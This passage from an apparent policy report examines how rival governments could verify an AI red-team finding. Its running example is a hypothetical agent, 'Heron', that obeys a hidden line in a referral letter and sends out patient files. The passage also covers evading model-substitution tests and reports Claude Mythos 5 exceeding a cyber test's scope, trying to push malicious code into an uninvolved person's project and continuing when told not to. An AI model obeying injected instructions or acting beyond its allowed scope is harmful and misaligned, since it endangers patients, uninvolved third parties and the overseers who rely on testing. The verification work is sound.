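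The false-alarm rate of *API-TAIL* never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider swapped out 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected the swap with 200 queries at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The team's adaptations of the two older tests, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, never caught a 10% swap involving the main substitutes. But *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with long answers. That weakness matters most here, because a developer in a dispute has little reason to substitute another developer's model when it has an earlier version of its own.

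All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside the company has one for Heron. Outsiders can still check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues do this with "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts the first token varies between runs, and a tiny change to the weights can stop it from varying.

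The team finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping the ones that draw more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference, and later checks for a change by sampling five prompts three times each. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored services changed and stayed changed. In one case, the hosting company confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

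*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that can detect a single step of extra training, but it needs the model's numerical probabilities, which most services do not provide.

The accusing laboratory should therefore have collected reference answers from Heron on March 3, alongside the attack. A laboratory repeating the attack in April could then check whether the service had changed since then. The check would not show what had changed, and a new server alone might trigger it. It is also unreliable if the developer is trying to defeat it. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who recognizes the test prompts can tune a new version to answer them as the old one did, and prompts made of random scraps of text are probably easy to recognize.

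### Attestation

Attestation gives much stronger evidence, provided that the developer cooperates. It is a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and data it ran. The hardware contains a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. An attested test of Heron could go as follows, adapting the general procedure in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026):

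1. The enclave loads the program that runs Heron, and the hardware records a hash of the program.
2. The program loads the weights and hashes them.
3. The tester sends the attack with a fresh random number, which prevents the developer from passing off an old record as a new one.
4. Heron answers. The program puts the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the input, the output and the random number into one record, either in full or as hashes.
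5. The hardware signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
6. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones the developer committed to.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that binds these same elements together in a signed record. Swapping the weights changes the hash in the record, and editing the answer afterwards invalidates the signature. Faced with a valid record, a host state could deny that its model was tested only by disowning the committed hash or alleging that the hardware was compromised.

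If the main processor checks the weights and then copies them to a separate graphics chip, someone could alter them in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the graphics chip to close that gap. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) also points out that a record shows that the model gave a particular answer, but not that it would give the same one again.

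### A working prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a system of this kind for safety tests. After an optional step that prepares a smaller version of the model, the developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, code and questions. Users can then talk to the model inside an enclave, and each answer comes with a record linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the response.

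This would suit two rivals fairly well because the accusing state would not have to show the developer its attack prompts, and the developer would not have to hand over its weights.

The prototype ran a quantized Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The paper's headline overhead of 21.7 times compares the processors without an enclave to the graphics chip. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip and was about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens per second.

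If the 50 Heron runs took 2,000 tokens each, running them in the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost less than six dollars, which is trivial for a dispute between governments. Size is a more serious limit, because a leading model would not fit in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but noted that these did not yet work across several chips.

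Attestation also can't reach backwards. The March runs went through an ordinary paid service, and no later record can show what answered them.

### Who has to trust the chip maker

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware, because the signature traces back to that company's certificate. In the prototype, that company was Amazon. A manufacturer that kept a way to produce valid signatures could sign a record of a test that never took place. It could also build in a hidden way to read the weights.

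If an American laboratory tests a Chinese model on an American chip, China has to believe that the chip's manufacturer would resist pressure from Washington to forge a damaging record or copy the model. If the chip is Chinese, the United States has to worry that the record was forged to make the model look safe. The health minister has both worries, and her country probably makes no such chips. A record is most convincing to her when it damages the chip maker's own country, for example when a Chinese chip signs a record of a Chinese model sending out the patient files.

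Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. If an American and a Chinese chip sign the same result, forging it would require both manufacturers to take part or someone to break both designs. The drawback is that one compromised enclave is enough to leak the weights or the test questions. The developer may well refuse to load its valuable weights onto its rival's chip.

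An honest manufacturer isn't enough either, because researchers have published several attacks on enclaves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that relying on features inside the chip has severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. As an alternative, they propose external devices that both sides inspect, such as taps that read the data passing between chips. Some versions could be added to existing hardware, but many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attack.

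### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the guarantee rests on cryptography instead of a vendor's honesty.

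The time needed to prove which model produced an answer has fallen fast. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the weights, so the method suits open-weight models. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and has handled a 400-billion-parameter model, though by default each proof covers only one token of output.

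These systems prove the behavior of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's main test, the converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Unless the developer serves the converted version, the host state can still say the proof concerns a different model.

### The tested model and the deployed model

Suppose the host state agrees to an attested test. The developer loads a file whose hash matches one it published before the dispute, the laboratory repeats the attack, and Heron ignores the hidden line in all 50 runs. Every signature is genuine, but the hospitals may still be using a different model, because the hash identifies only the file in the enclave. The developer may have done this innocently, by moving the paid service to a newer version. This gap can also work against the accusing state, because even if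 the committed file fails the test, a filter that the laboratory did not have may protect the hospitals.

Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to make sure the enclave contains the same code and weights during evaluation and deployment. The signed answers in Schnabl's design would let each hospital check this for itself. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves, and Ristea and Mavroudis write that the key-management systems for doing so at commercial scale do not yet exist.

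Until they do, the minister could ask the laboratory to run a few hundred ordinary hospital requests through the tested file and record the answers. Her hospitals could then send the same requests from their normal accounts and compare the answers. This would probably expose a swap to a very different model, but it could easily miss a swap to a closely related version of Heron.

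## Keeping a record of the attack that both sides can trust

Even if both governments agree on which version of Heron the laboratory tested, they can still disagree about what the laboratory did to it. The accusing state's summary reports 31 successes in 50 attempts but gives the host state no way to check any of them. Adding a screenshot would barely help because, as tairc points out, it can leave out earlier turns of the conversation, the settings, the state of the tools, and any retries that changed the outcome.

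### What a complete record contains

In a chat test the model only reads and writes text, so the record can be fairly short. It should hold every message in order, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, the model's name and version, the time of each request, each answer exactly as the service returned it, and the judge's decision on each attempt. Many services attach an identifier to every answer, and the laboratory should keep that too so the developer can find the same exchange in its server logs.

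An agent test needs a fuller record, because an agent such as Heron changes files and uses tools, and its next step depends on what it finds. The table is a worked example for the hospital test.

| Part of the test | What the laboratory should save | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A full copy of the simulated network, with its hash | A second laboratory can't tell whether it has rebuilt the same hospital. |
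| Documents | The referral letter as a file, not a printout | A printout may not show the hidden line. |
| Tools | Every command from Heron and every reply, with times | Nobody can tell whether Heron sent the email or another program did. |
| Websites | Each page as Heron received it | The page may be different the next day. |
| Memory | Anything Heron carried over from earlier runs | Run 29 may have influenced run 30. |
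| Ending state | Changed files and the mail server's log | Heron may have reported sending records that never left. |

Live websites are much harder to preserve than a simulated hospital. In a cybersecurity test that it reported in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A laboratory can save the pages that an agent received and the commands that it sent, but it can't return other people's websites and accounts to their earlier state, so anyone repeating such a test would have to use copies.

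The laboratory may also be unable to record a model's full reasoning, because some developers show customers only a summary and keep the full text only on their own servers.

### How a hash chain exposes later edits

A laboratory could hash its finished log, just as a developer hashes a weights file. With a *hash chain*, it can hash the log run by run. The logging program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on the whole log up to that point.

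Real chains use a function such as SHA-256, but this example uses a simpler rule to show the principle. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Each entry below is the run number followed by 1 if Heron sent the records or 0 if it ignored the hidden line. The chain starts from 425, which stands for the fingerprint of the test plan. The entry for run 1 is 10, and 425 × 7 + 10 = 2,985, so the fingerprint is 985.

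| Run | Outcome | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes run 3 to "sent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignored | 10 | 985 | 985 |
| 2 | Sent | 21 | 916 | 916 |
| 3 | Ignored | 30 | 442 | 443 |
| 4 | Sent | 41 | 135 | 142 |

The edit to run 3 also changes the fingerprint for run 4 and would change every later one. If someone deletes run 3, the chain ends in 453.

The chain alone doesn't stop anyone from cheating, because a laboratory that edits run 3 can recalculate everything after it and hand over a tidy log ending in 142. The edit comes to light only if somebody else already has the number 135. The laboratory therefore needs a dated commitment. On the evening of March 4 it could publish 135, or send it to the health minister's government. Anyone who later receives the log can redo the arithmetic and see whether it still ends in 135. (A forger could easily find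 another log that ends in the same three digits, but not one with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.)

A commitment reveals only edits made after it. If the laboratory commits once, a week after the test, it has had a week to rewrite the log, so it should send out a fingerprint after every run. It could also commit to different logs with different holders and later mention only the one it likes. To prevent that, all its commitments should go on a single public list under its name.

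### Why both sides should sign during the test

A laboratory that keeps its log alone can still invent all 50 runs and publish every fingerprint on time. Countersigning makes this much harder. After each run, a representative of the developer adds a digital signature to the fingerprint, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The next run begins only after she signs. If she sees only the fingerprint, her signature proves only that the fingerprint existed when she signed it. If she also sees the prompt and the answer, her signature confirms the exchange itself, and her government can't easily claim later that it was invented. The accusing state can't alter the entry either, because it would need a new signature from her.

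The developer of a hosted model could automate this, since every prompt and answer already passes through its servers. Attestation would work similarly, except that the hardware would sign instead of the representative.

The main drawback of countersigning is that the developer knows about the test. It could recognize the laboratory's account and route that account's requests to a more cautious version of Heron. It could also stop signing as soon as a run goes badly, so both sides should agree beforehand that an unsigned run still counts, and have a neutral observer record what happened. Countersigning is therefore realistic only for a later test that both sides have accepted, and it can't help with the March runs.

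### What a perfect log cannot prove

A laboratory can still mislead with a log that passes all these checks. Suppose the hidden instruction really works in 10% of attempts. The laboratory makes 310 attempts, about 31 of which succeed, then leaves out 260 of the failures and reports 31 successes in 50 attempts, the same 62% as before. The omission would leave a gap if the laboratory had put all 310 attempts in one chain and committed as it went, but not if it had started a new chain for each attempt, because it could then discard whole chains.

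The host state can do the same in reverse. If Heron obeys the hidden line 10% of the time, a set of ten runs has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing no failures. A developer that discards the sets with failures would typically need about three tries to get a clean one to show the press.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.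 Even a perfectly sealed copy of the July results would have left out the fourth incident.

A log also doesn't prove which model produced the text. The laboratory could run the attack on a model it had trained to obey hidden instructions, label the output "Heron 2.1", and log it accurately. The transcript would look genuine because an AI model did write it. Signed answers from the developer would rule this out. Without them, the best evidence may be the identifiers attached to the answers. If the developer finds them in its logs, the exchange took place. If it says it can't find them, the minister has learned little, since the developer controls those logs.

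### Registering the test and counting every attempt

Drug trials with disappointing results have often gone unpublished, and many journals now refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. No similar public registry appears to exist for government tests of foreign AI models, although CAISI committed in advance to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4, which served part of the same purpose.

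A registered plan for Heron would give the number of runs, the dates, the scoring rule, and how crashed runs are handled. The attack would appear only as a hash, so the developer couldn't block it before the test. If the log's chain starts from the plan's fingerprint, as the toy example's chain starts from 425, nobody can later attach the log to a different plan. If the laboratory registers a test and never reports it, everyone can see that a result is missing.

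Testers can't register an attack before they invent it, and much of red-teaming is trial and error. tairc suggests letting people explore freely and then measuring what they find in a more controlled way. The Heron laboratory made 120 trial runs to choose its instruction and 50 more to measure it. It could have logged all 170 runs and registered only the last 50. Secret rehearsals would then matter much less, since only the registered runs would count toward the result.

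With a hosted model, the developer's bill is a rough check on the number of attempts. If the log contains 170 runs and the laboratory paid for ten times as many, the laboratory needs to explain the difference. But it could have rehearsed the attack from a second account, and there is no bill if the model runs on the laboratory's own computers.

For a test that both sides have accepted, the logging program can run on a jointly controlled machine between the laboratory and Heron. Changing anything on the machine would require one administrator from each side. The machine would also immediately send each side a copy of every message, so a missing entry would be noticeable unless both sides had deleted it.

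The British test of Mythos 5 shows the value of a full count on a smaller scale. Nine alarming transcripts could have come from nine runs or nine thousand, and a buyer would treat the two cases very differently. The institute reported the total of 43 runs, and Anthropic published an analysis of the nine transcripts alongside a second report from the institute. But Britain and the United States are allies, and DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published a similar analysis to accompany the American evaluations of its models.

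### Who should see the attack

The host state needs the exact attack to check the finding, but publishing the attack would make it available to everyone else. *To Err is AI* (2024), which describes a public trial of flaw reporting for language models, notes that disclosure helps users protect themselves but also gives bad actors a guide to flaws that developers haven't yet fixed.

A complete record also reveals which tools the accusing state's testers have, how they search for weaknesses, and perhaps which accounts they use. Similar worries led the United States to withhold much of its evidence for years after it accused Russia of breaking the INF missile treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, discusses the problem for a possible US–Chinese agreement to monitor AI training. He points out that a state has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with future AI systems,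 as well as what it can learn today.

An attack on Heron might also work on the accusing state's own models, because some flaws affect many AI systems at once (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). Before sending the record abroad, the accusing state would probably want to try the attack on those models and warn their developers.

*Tiered disclosure* is a compromise in which different people receive different parts of the record. For Heron it could work as follows:

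1. Before anyone shows it the attack, the developer commits to the version that the laboratory tested and agrees to keep it available.
2. The laboratory encrypts the full record, deposits it with a neutral holder, and publishes the hash of the unencrypted version.
3. The host state receives the full record, computes the hash and confirms that it matches.
4. The public gets the claim sheet without the text of the attack, together with the hash, the number of attempts and a description of what is missing.
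5. The holder opens the sealed copy only in circumstances that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as an accusation that one of them has altered the record, or a repeat test by a neutral laboratory.

The neutral holder would be an obvious target for spies. To reduce the danger, the laboratory could split the decryption key into three pieces, any two of which open the file, and give one piece each to the accusing state, the host state and the holder. A thief who broke into the holder's computers would then get an unreadable file. The holder and the host state could still open it together if the accusing state refused.

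Daley similarly proposes that, in studies of how a state might evade monitoring, a jointly trusted panel keep the most sensitive methods secret and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. He also wants the inspected side to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For Heron, that would mean logging every time anyone opened the sealed copy. Daley accepts that none of this works if the parties distrust the panel. Two rivals might also take longer to agree on its members than to run the test.

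### What software security and AI flaw reporting offer

Software security already has a routine called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a fix (often 90 days), and then publishes. If the flaw affects several manufacturers, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all.

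Tiered disclosure borrows its private first step from software, where a fix usually ends the matter. A dispute between states can continue after the fix. If Heron's developer fixes the fault and withdraws the old version, it protects the hospitals but also destroys the best evidence that the accusing state was right, so the developer has to preserve the tested version. A deadline would be worth borrowing too. If the host state had not given a specific answer within 90 days, for example, the accusing state could show the full record to laboratories in other countries. That would give the host state a reason to do more than call the finding a smear.

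Flaw reporting for AI is much less developed. In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues proposed standard report forms, legal protection for testers acting in good faith, and a shared system for getting reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI*, also by Longpre and colleagues, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight of the 12 coordinated with other organizations, nine allowed public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

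The forms also miss details that would matter in a dispute. Developers told the team that they needed to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it, and where the tester was, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. A report filed on one of those forms could easily start the argument over which version of Heron the laboratory had tested.

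FLARE-AI is a form with six required questions. It produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and can send it to many developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. It doesn't keep a central store of reports, partly because attackers could break into one to find unfixed flaws. That is sensible for ordinary reporting, but it leaves nobody holding the sealed copy that two governments in a dispute would need. The team consulted mainly North American and European organizations, and no Chinese developers. An American laboratory could use the format to describe a flaw in a Chinese model, but someone in China would still have to be willing to accept the report.

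### When withheld evidence changes a reviewer's view

Under tiered disclosure, the public has to rely on people who have seen more than it has. A recent case suggests that much can depend on what stays private. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) and let METR read an internal version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that section.

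Their best guess was that Anthropic's main conclusion was right and the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence implied. Readers of the public version could not have known that the hidden material weakened one of the reasons for the conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

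A reviewer who reads the redacted material may still agree with the main conclusion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, though it could have vetoed the review or blacked out parts of it. Anthropic redacted far more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic thought the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public risk report described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two, while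 the private version described a speedup above two as plausible. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR did keep the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, stated in a single sentence that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

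A record can sometimes say more about what it leaves out without revealing much of it. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August report. Claude, which the company had asked to review the risk assessment, rated that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

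For Heron, a reviewer with access to the sealed copy could write a similar statement for the minister. The reviewer might confirm that the log contains all 170 runs, that the 31 successes meet the scoring rule, and that the only important omission is the wording of the attack. If the reviewer had found that the hidden instruction was a page long instead of one line, they could report that too without quoting it. The reviewer would need the right to publish the statement over either government's objections, a stronger right than METR had in October.

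## Repeating a test on a model whose answers vary

A sealed record lets another laboratory send Heron exactly the same attack, but Heron may not respond the same way. The attack was identical in all 50 of the original runs, yet Heron sent the patient records in 31 and ignored the hidden line in the other 19. Before a second laboratory can say the first was wrong, it has to work out how much their results can be expected to differ by chance.

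### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual pick may change only an adjective in a chat, but in an agent test it can change which file Heron opens first, and the rest of the run may depend on that file.

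Testers can switch off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The answers then vary much less, but rounding can still change them. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds a second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors and then combine the results. A different split gives slightly different probabilities, which can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

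The way a chip splits up its sums can depend on other customers' requests. To save money, a service processes many people's requests together in a batch, and its software may divide the work differently for a batch of five than for a batch of fifty. A laboratory could therefore get different answers to the same test at noon and at three in the morning, even if nobody had changed the model, and it cannot see whose requests shared the batch.

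### Removing the variation, or checking in spite of it

Horace He and colleagues at the American company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a large open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

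He's team then rewrote the model's basic operations so that the chip split the sums in the same way whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The new operations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Two rival laboratories could use this method to reproduce a transcript from an open-weight model exactly. They would need the same weights, software, settings and type of chip. If the temperature was above zero, they would also need the same seed, which is the number that starts the random draw. A mismatch would then point to a difference in the setup rather than chance. Only the developer can arrange these conditions for a hosted model like Heron.

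Exact repetition helps to show that a transcript is genuine, but it can't establish a rate, because 200 identical runs provide only one observation. The hospitals will use Heron with ordinary random draws and thousands of different letters, so a laboratory measuring the rate still has to vary the seed, the letters or both.

*DiFR*, also from 2025, describes a way to check a model's output despite this variation. Whoever runs the model records the seed. A checker with a trusted copy of the model then works out, for each token in the text, which one the same seed should have selected. Harmless rounding causes a few mismatches, nearly all between tokens with almost equal scores, while a different model causes more mismatches, with larger gaps between the scores. The method distinguished a model with heavily rounded weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. A third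 party could use it to check an old log without running the attack again if the laboratory had saved the seeds and a trusted party held the weights. The March runs on Heron meet neither condition.

### What a failed rerun proves

Suppose the accusing laboratory responds to the complaint about the email filter by testing Heron again with the filter on. This time the records leak in 12 of 200 tries, or 6%. That is a new finding with its own claim sheet. The host state's laboratory then runs the same attack 20 times, sees no successes, and announces that it has refuted the finding.

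Failing to reproduce a fault in 20 tries does not show that the fault is absent. If the model has the fault described and it appears in 6% of tries, a laboratory has a 29% chance (0.94^20) of not seeing it in 20 independent tries.

To find out how many tries the host state needs, let *p* be the success rate per try and *n* the number of tries. The chance of no success at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that must be no more than 5%:

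(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

At 6% the answer is 49 tries. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate, which gives 50.

But 6% is only an estimate. With twelve successes in 200 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 3.5% to 10.2% (by Wilson's method), so a careful host would plan for the low end.

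| Success rate per try | Chance of seeing nothing in 20 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (the original finding) | Practically zero | 4 |
| 10.2% | 12% | 28 |
| 6% | 29% | 49 |
| 3.5% | 49% | 85 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The same method applied to the host's result, no successes in 20 attempts, gives an interval from zero to about 16%. That contains the accusing state's entire interval, so the two laboratories' results do not contradict each other. Against the 62% success rate claimed in the original finding, 20 failures in a row would be strong evidence that something had changed, although the cause could be the model, the settings or the claim.

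These calculations assume that the tries are independent, but often they are not. The accusing laboratory might have written 20 referral letters and run each ten times. If all 12 successes came from two letters, the finding depends mostly on those two, and the true uncertainty is much wider than 3.5% to 10.2%. A host that wrote its own letters could run hundreds of tries without a success, even if both sides reported honestly. The log should therefore show which letter each success came from.

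### A rule for "reproduced", "not reproduced" and "undecided"

The two governments will argue less about the result if they agree beforehand on what to call it. The following rule is a proposal.

They first choose a floor, the lowest rate at which the finding would still matter, and fix the number of runs. The laboratory completes all of them and calculates the 95% interval for the rate. The finding is *reproduced* if the whole interval is above the floor, *not reproduced* if the whole interval is below it, and *undecided* if the floor lies inside the interval.

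With a floor of 2% and 300 runs, 11 or more successes would count as reproduced, none or one as not reproduced, and two to ten as undecided. If Heron's true rate is 6%, a rerun has about a 97% chance of reproducing the finding. If it is 3.5%, the chance is about even, and most of the remaining results would be undecided. The host's 20 tries could never yield "not reproduced" under this rule, because even with zero successes the interval would still include the 2% floor.

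Neither side should be able to stop the test early. If the host or the accuser can stop whenever the score favors it, it will eventually get a favorable score. If the result is undecided, they can run one more batch, of a size they agreed on at the start.

The two states will probably argue longest over the floor, since the host state gains from a high one and the accusing state from a low one. The floor should depend on how many chances an attacker gets. For a model that people can download and query endlessly, even a rate of 0.1% might matter, and a laboratory would need 2,995 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that rare at least once.

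An existence claim needs a simpler rule, because one success is enough to prove it, provided that success is genuine. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, 300 runs of a perfectly safe model have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

"Not reproduced" means that the behavior was rarer than the floor in this rerun, not that the first laboratory lied. The next step is to check whether the rerun used the same model and setup.

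### Why the best of many attacks does worse when rerun

Red-teamers usually try many attacks and report the one that worked best. That attack's score is likely to fall when somebody reruns it, even if nobody has cheated and the model is the same.

The earlier example of forty hidden instructions, each of which works half the time, shows why. The best of them scores about 65% by luck. When another laboratory reruns it, the score falls back to about its true rate of 50%. The host state may call this a failed reproduction, or claim credit for a fix it never made.

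In practice, some instructions are better than others, so the top-scoring instruction in a search usually scores well partly because it is better and partly by luck. Luck accounts for more of its score when the laboratory tries more instructions and runs each one fewer times.

The search can also select for mistakes by the judge. If an AI judge tends to count long, confident answers as harmful, the winning attack may be the one that draws out long, confident answers. A second laboratory with a stricter judge would then report a much lower rate of harmful answers, even from identical transcripts.

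A rerun should therefore be compared only with a rate measured after the choice, such as the Heron laboratory's 31 in 50. If the accusing state has published only the winner's score from the search, everyone should expect a lower rate on the rerun, and it is more useful to check whether the new rate is still above the floor.

### Patches and frozen copies

Suppose the developer patches Heron in the week after the accusation, and the attack then fails in all 200 tries. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.9%, just under the 2% floor, so the new version passes this test. But the result cannot show whether the accusation was right. To check that, the laboratory also has to test the old version, preferably in the same week and on the same equipment. If the old version passes too, either the finding was wrong or the rerun missed a condition that mattered.

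Repeating the test depends on someone having kept the old version of the model. A fair rule would require the developer to preserve the tested model unchanged from the moment it receives the accusation until the dispute ends. The preserved copy would have to include the whole configuration, not only the weights. The developer could still withdraw that version from ordinary customers. Storage is cheap. Keeping old serving software working for a year is more trouble, but it still costs little compared with losing an export market.

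If the duty to keep a model starts only with the accusation, the developer may already have replaced the version the laboratory tested. Developers could mostly solve this by keeping every released version for a fixed period, perhaps two years. The problem hardly arises for open-weight models, since anyone can keep a copy.

The accusing laboratory should also preserve its test environment. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access after the July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5. This was responsible, but it also meant that the original test conditions no longer existed. A saved copy of the environment, cut off from the internet, would let others study those conditions safely.

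Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without first submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. But the institute included Mythos 5.1 in experiments it published in October, and could compare it directly with Mythos 5 because the older model was still available.

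### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The incident took place between July 25 and 28. The institute had run seven models 122 times on simulated networks, and in ten of those runs the models took a total of 19 actions on the real internet outside the test's scope, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to someone who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

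A rival government could have found several grounds for denial here. The institute had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. Some of its instructions were also faulty, because they barred models from the network they needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

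Simply repeating the test would have been a poor way to settle these questions. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% for the true rate, but it attacked the software project in only one run. If the true rate of such attacks was one in 43, a laboratory that repeated all 43 runs would have a 36% chance of never seeing one. It would need 128 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and reproducing the attack would mean attacking another uninvolved party.

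The institute and Anthropic therefore restarted the model in simulation from partway through the bad run, and each published its results on October 23. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the software replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes taking such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removing wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and letting the model continue. A simulator with no internet access generated the replies to the model's commands.

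They then added up to 16 statements to the summary, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 30%.

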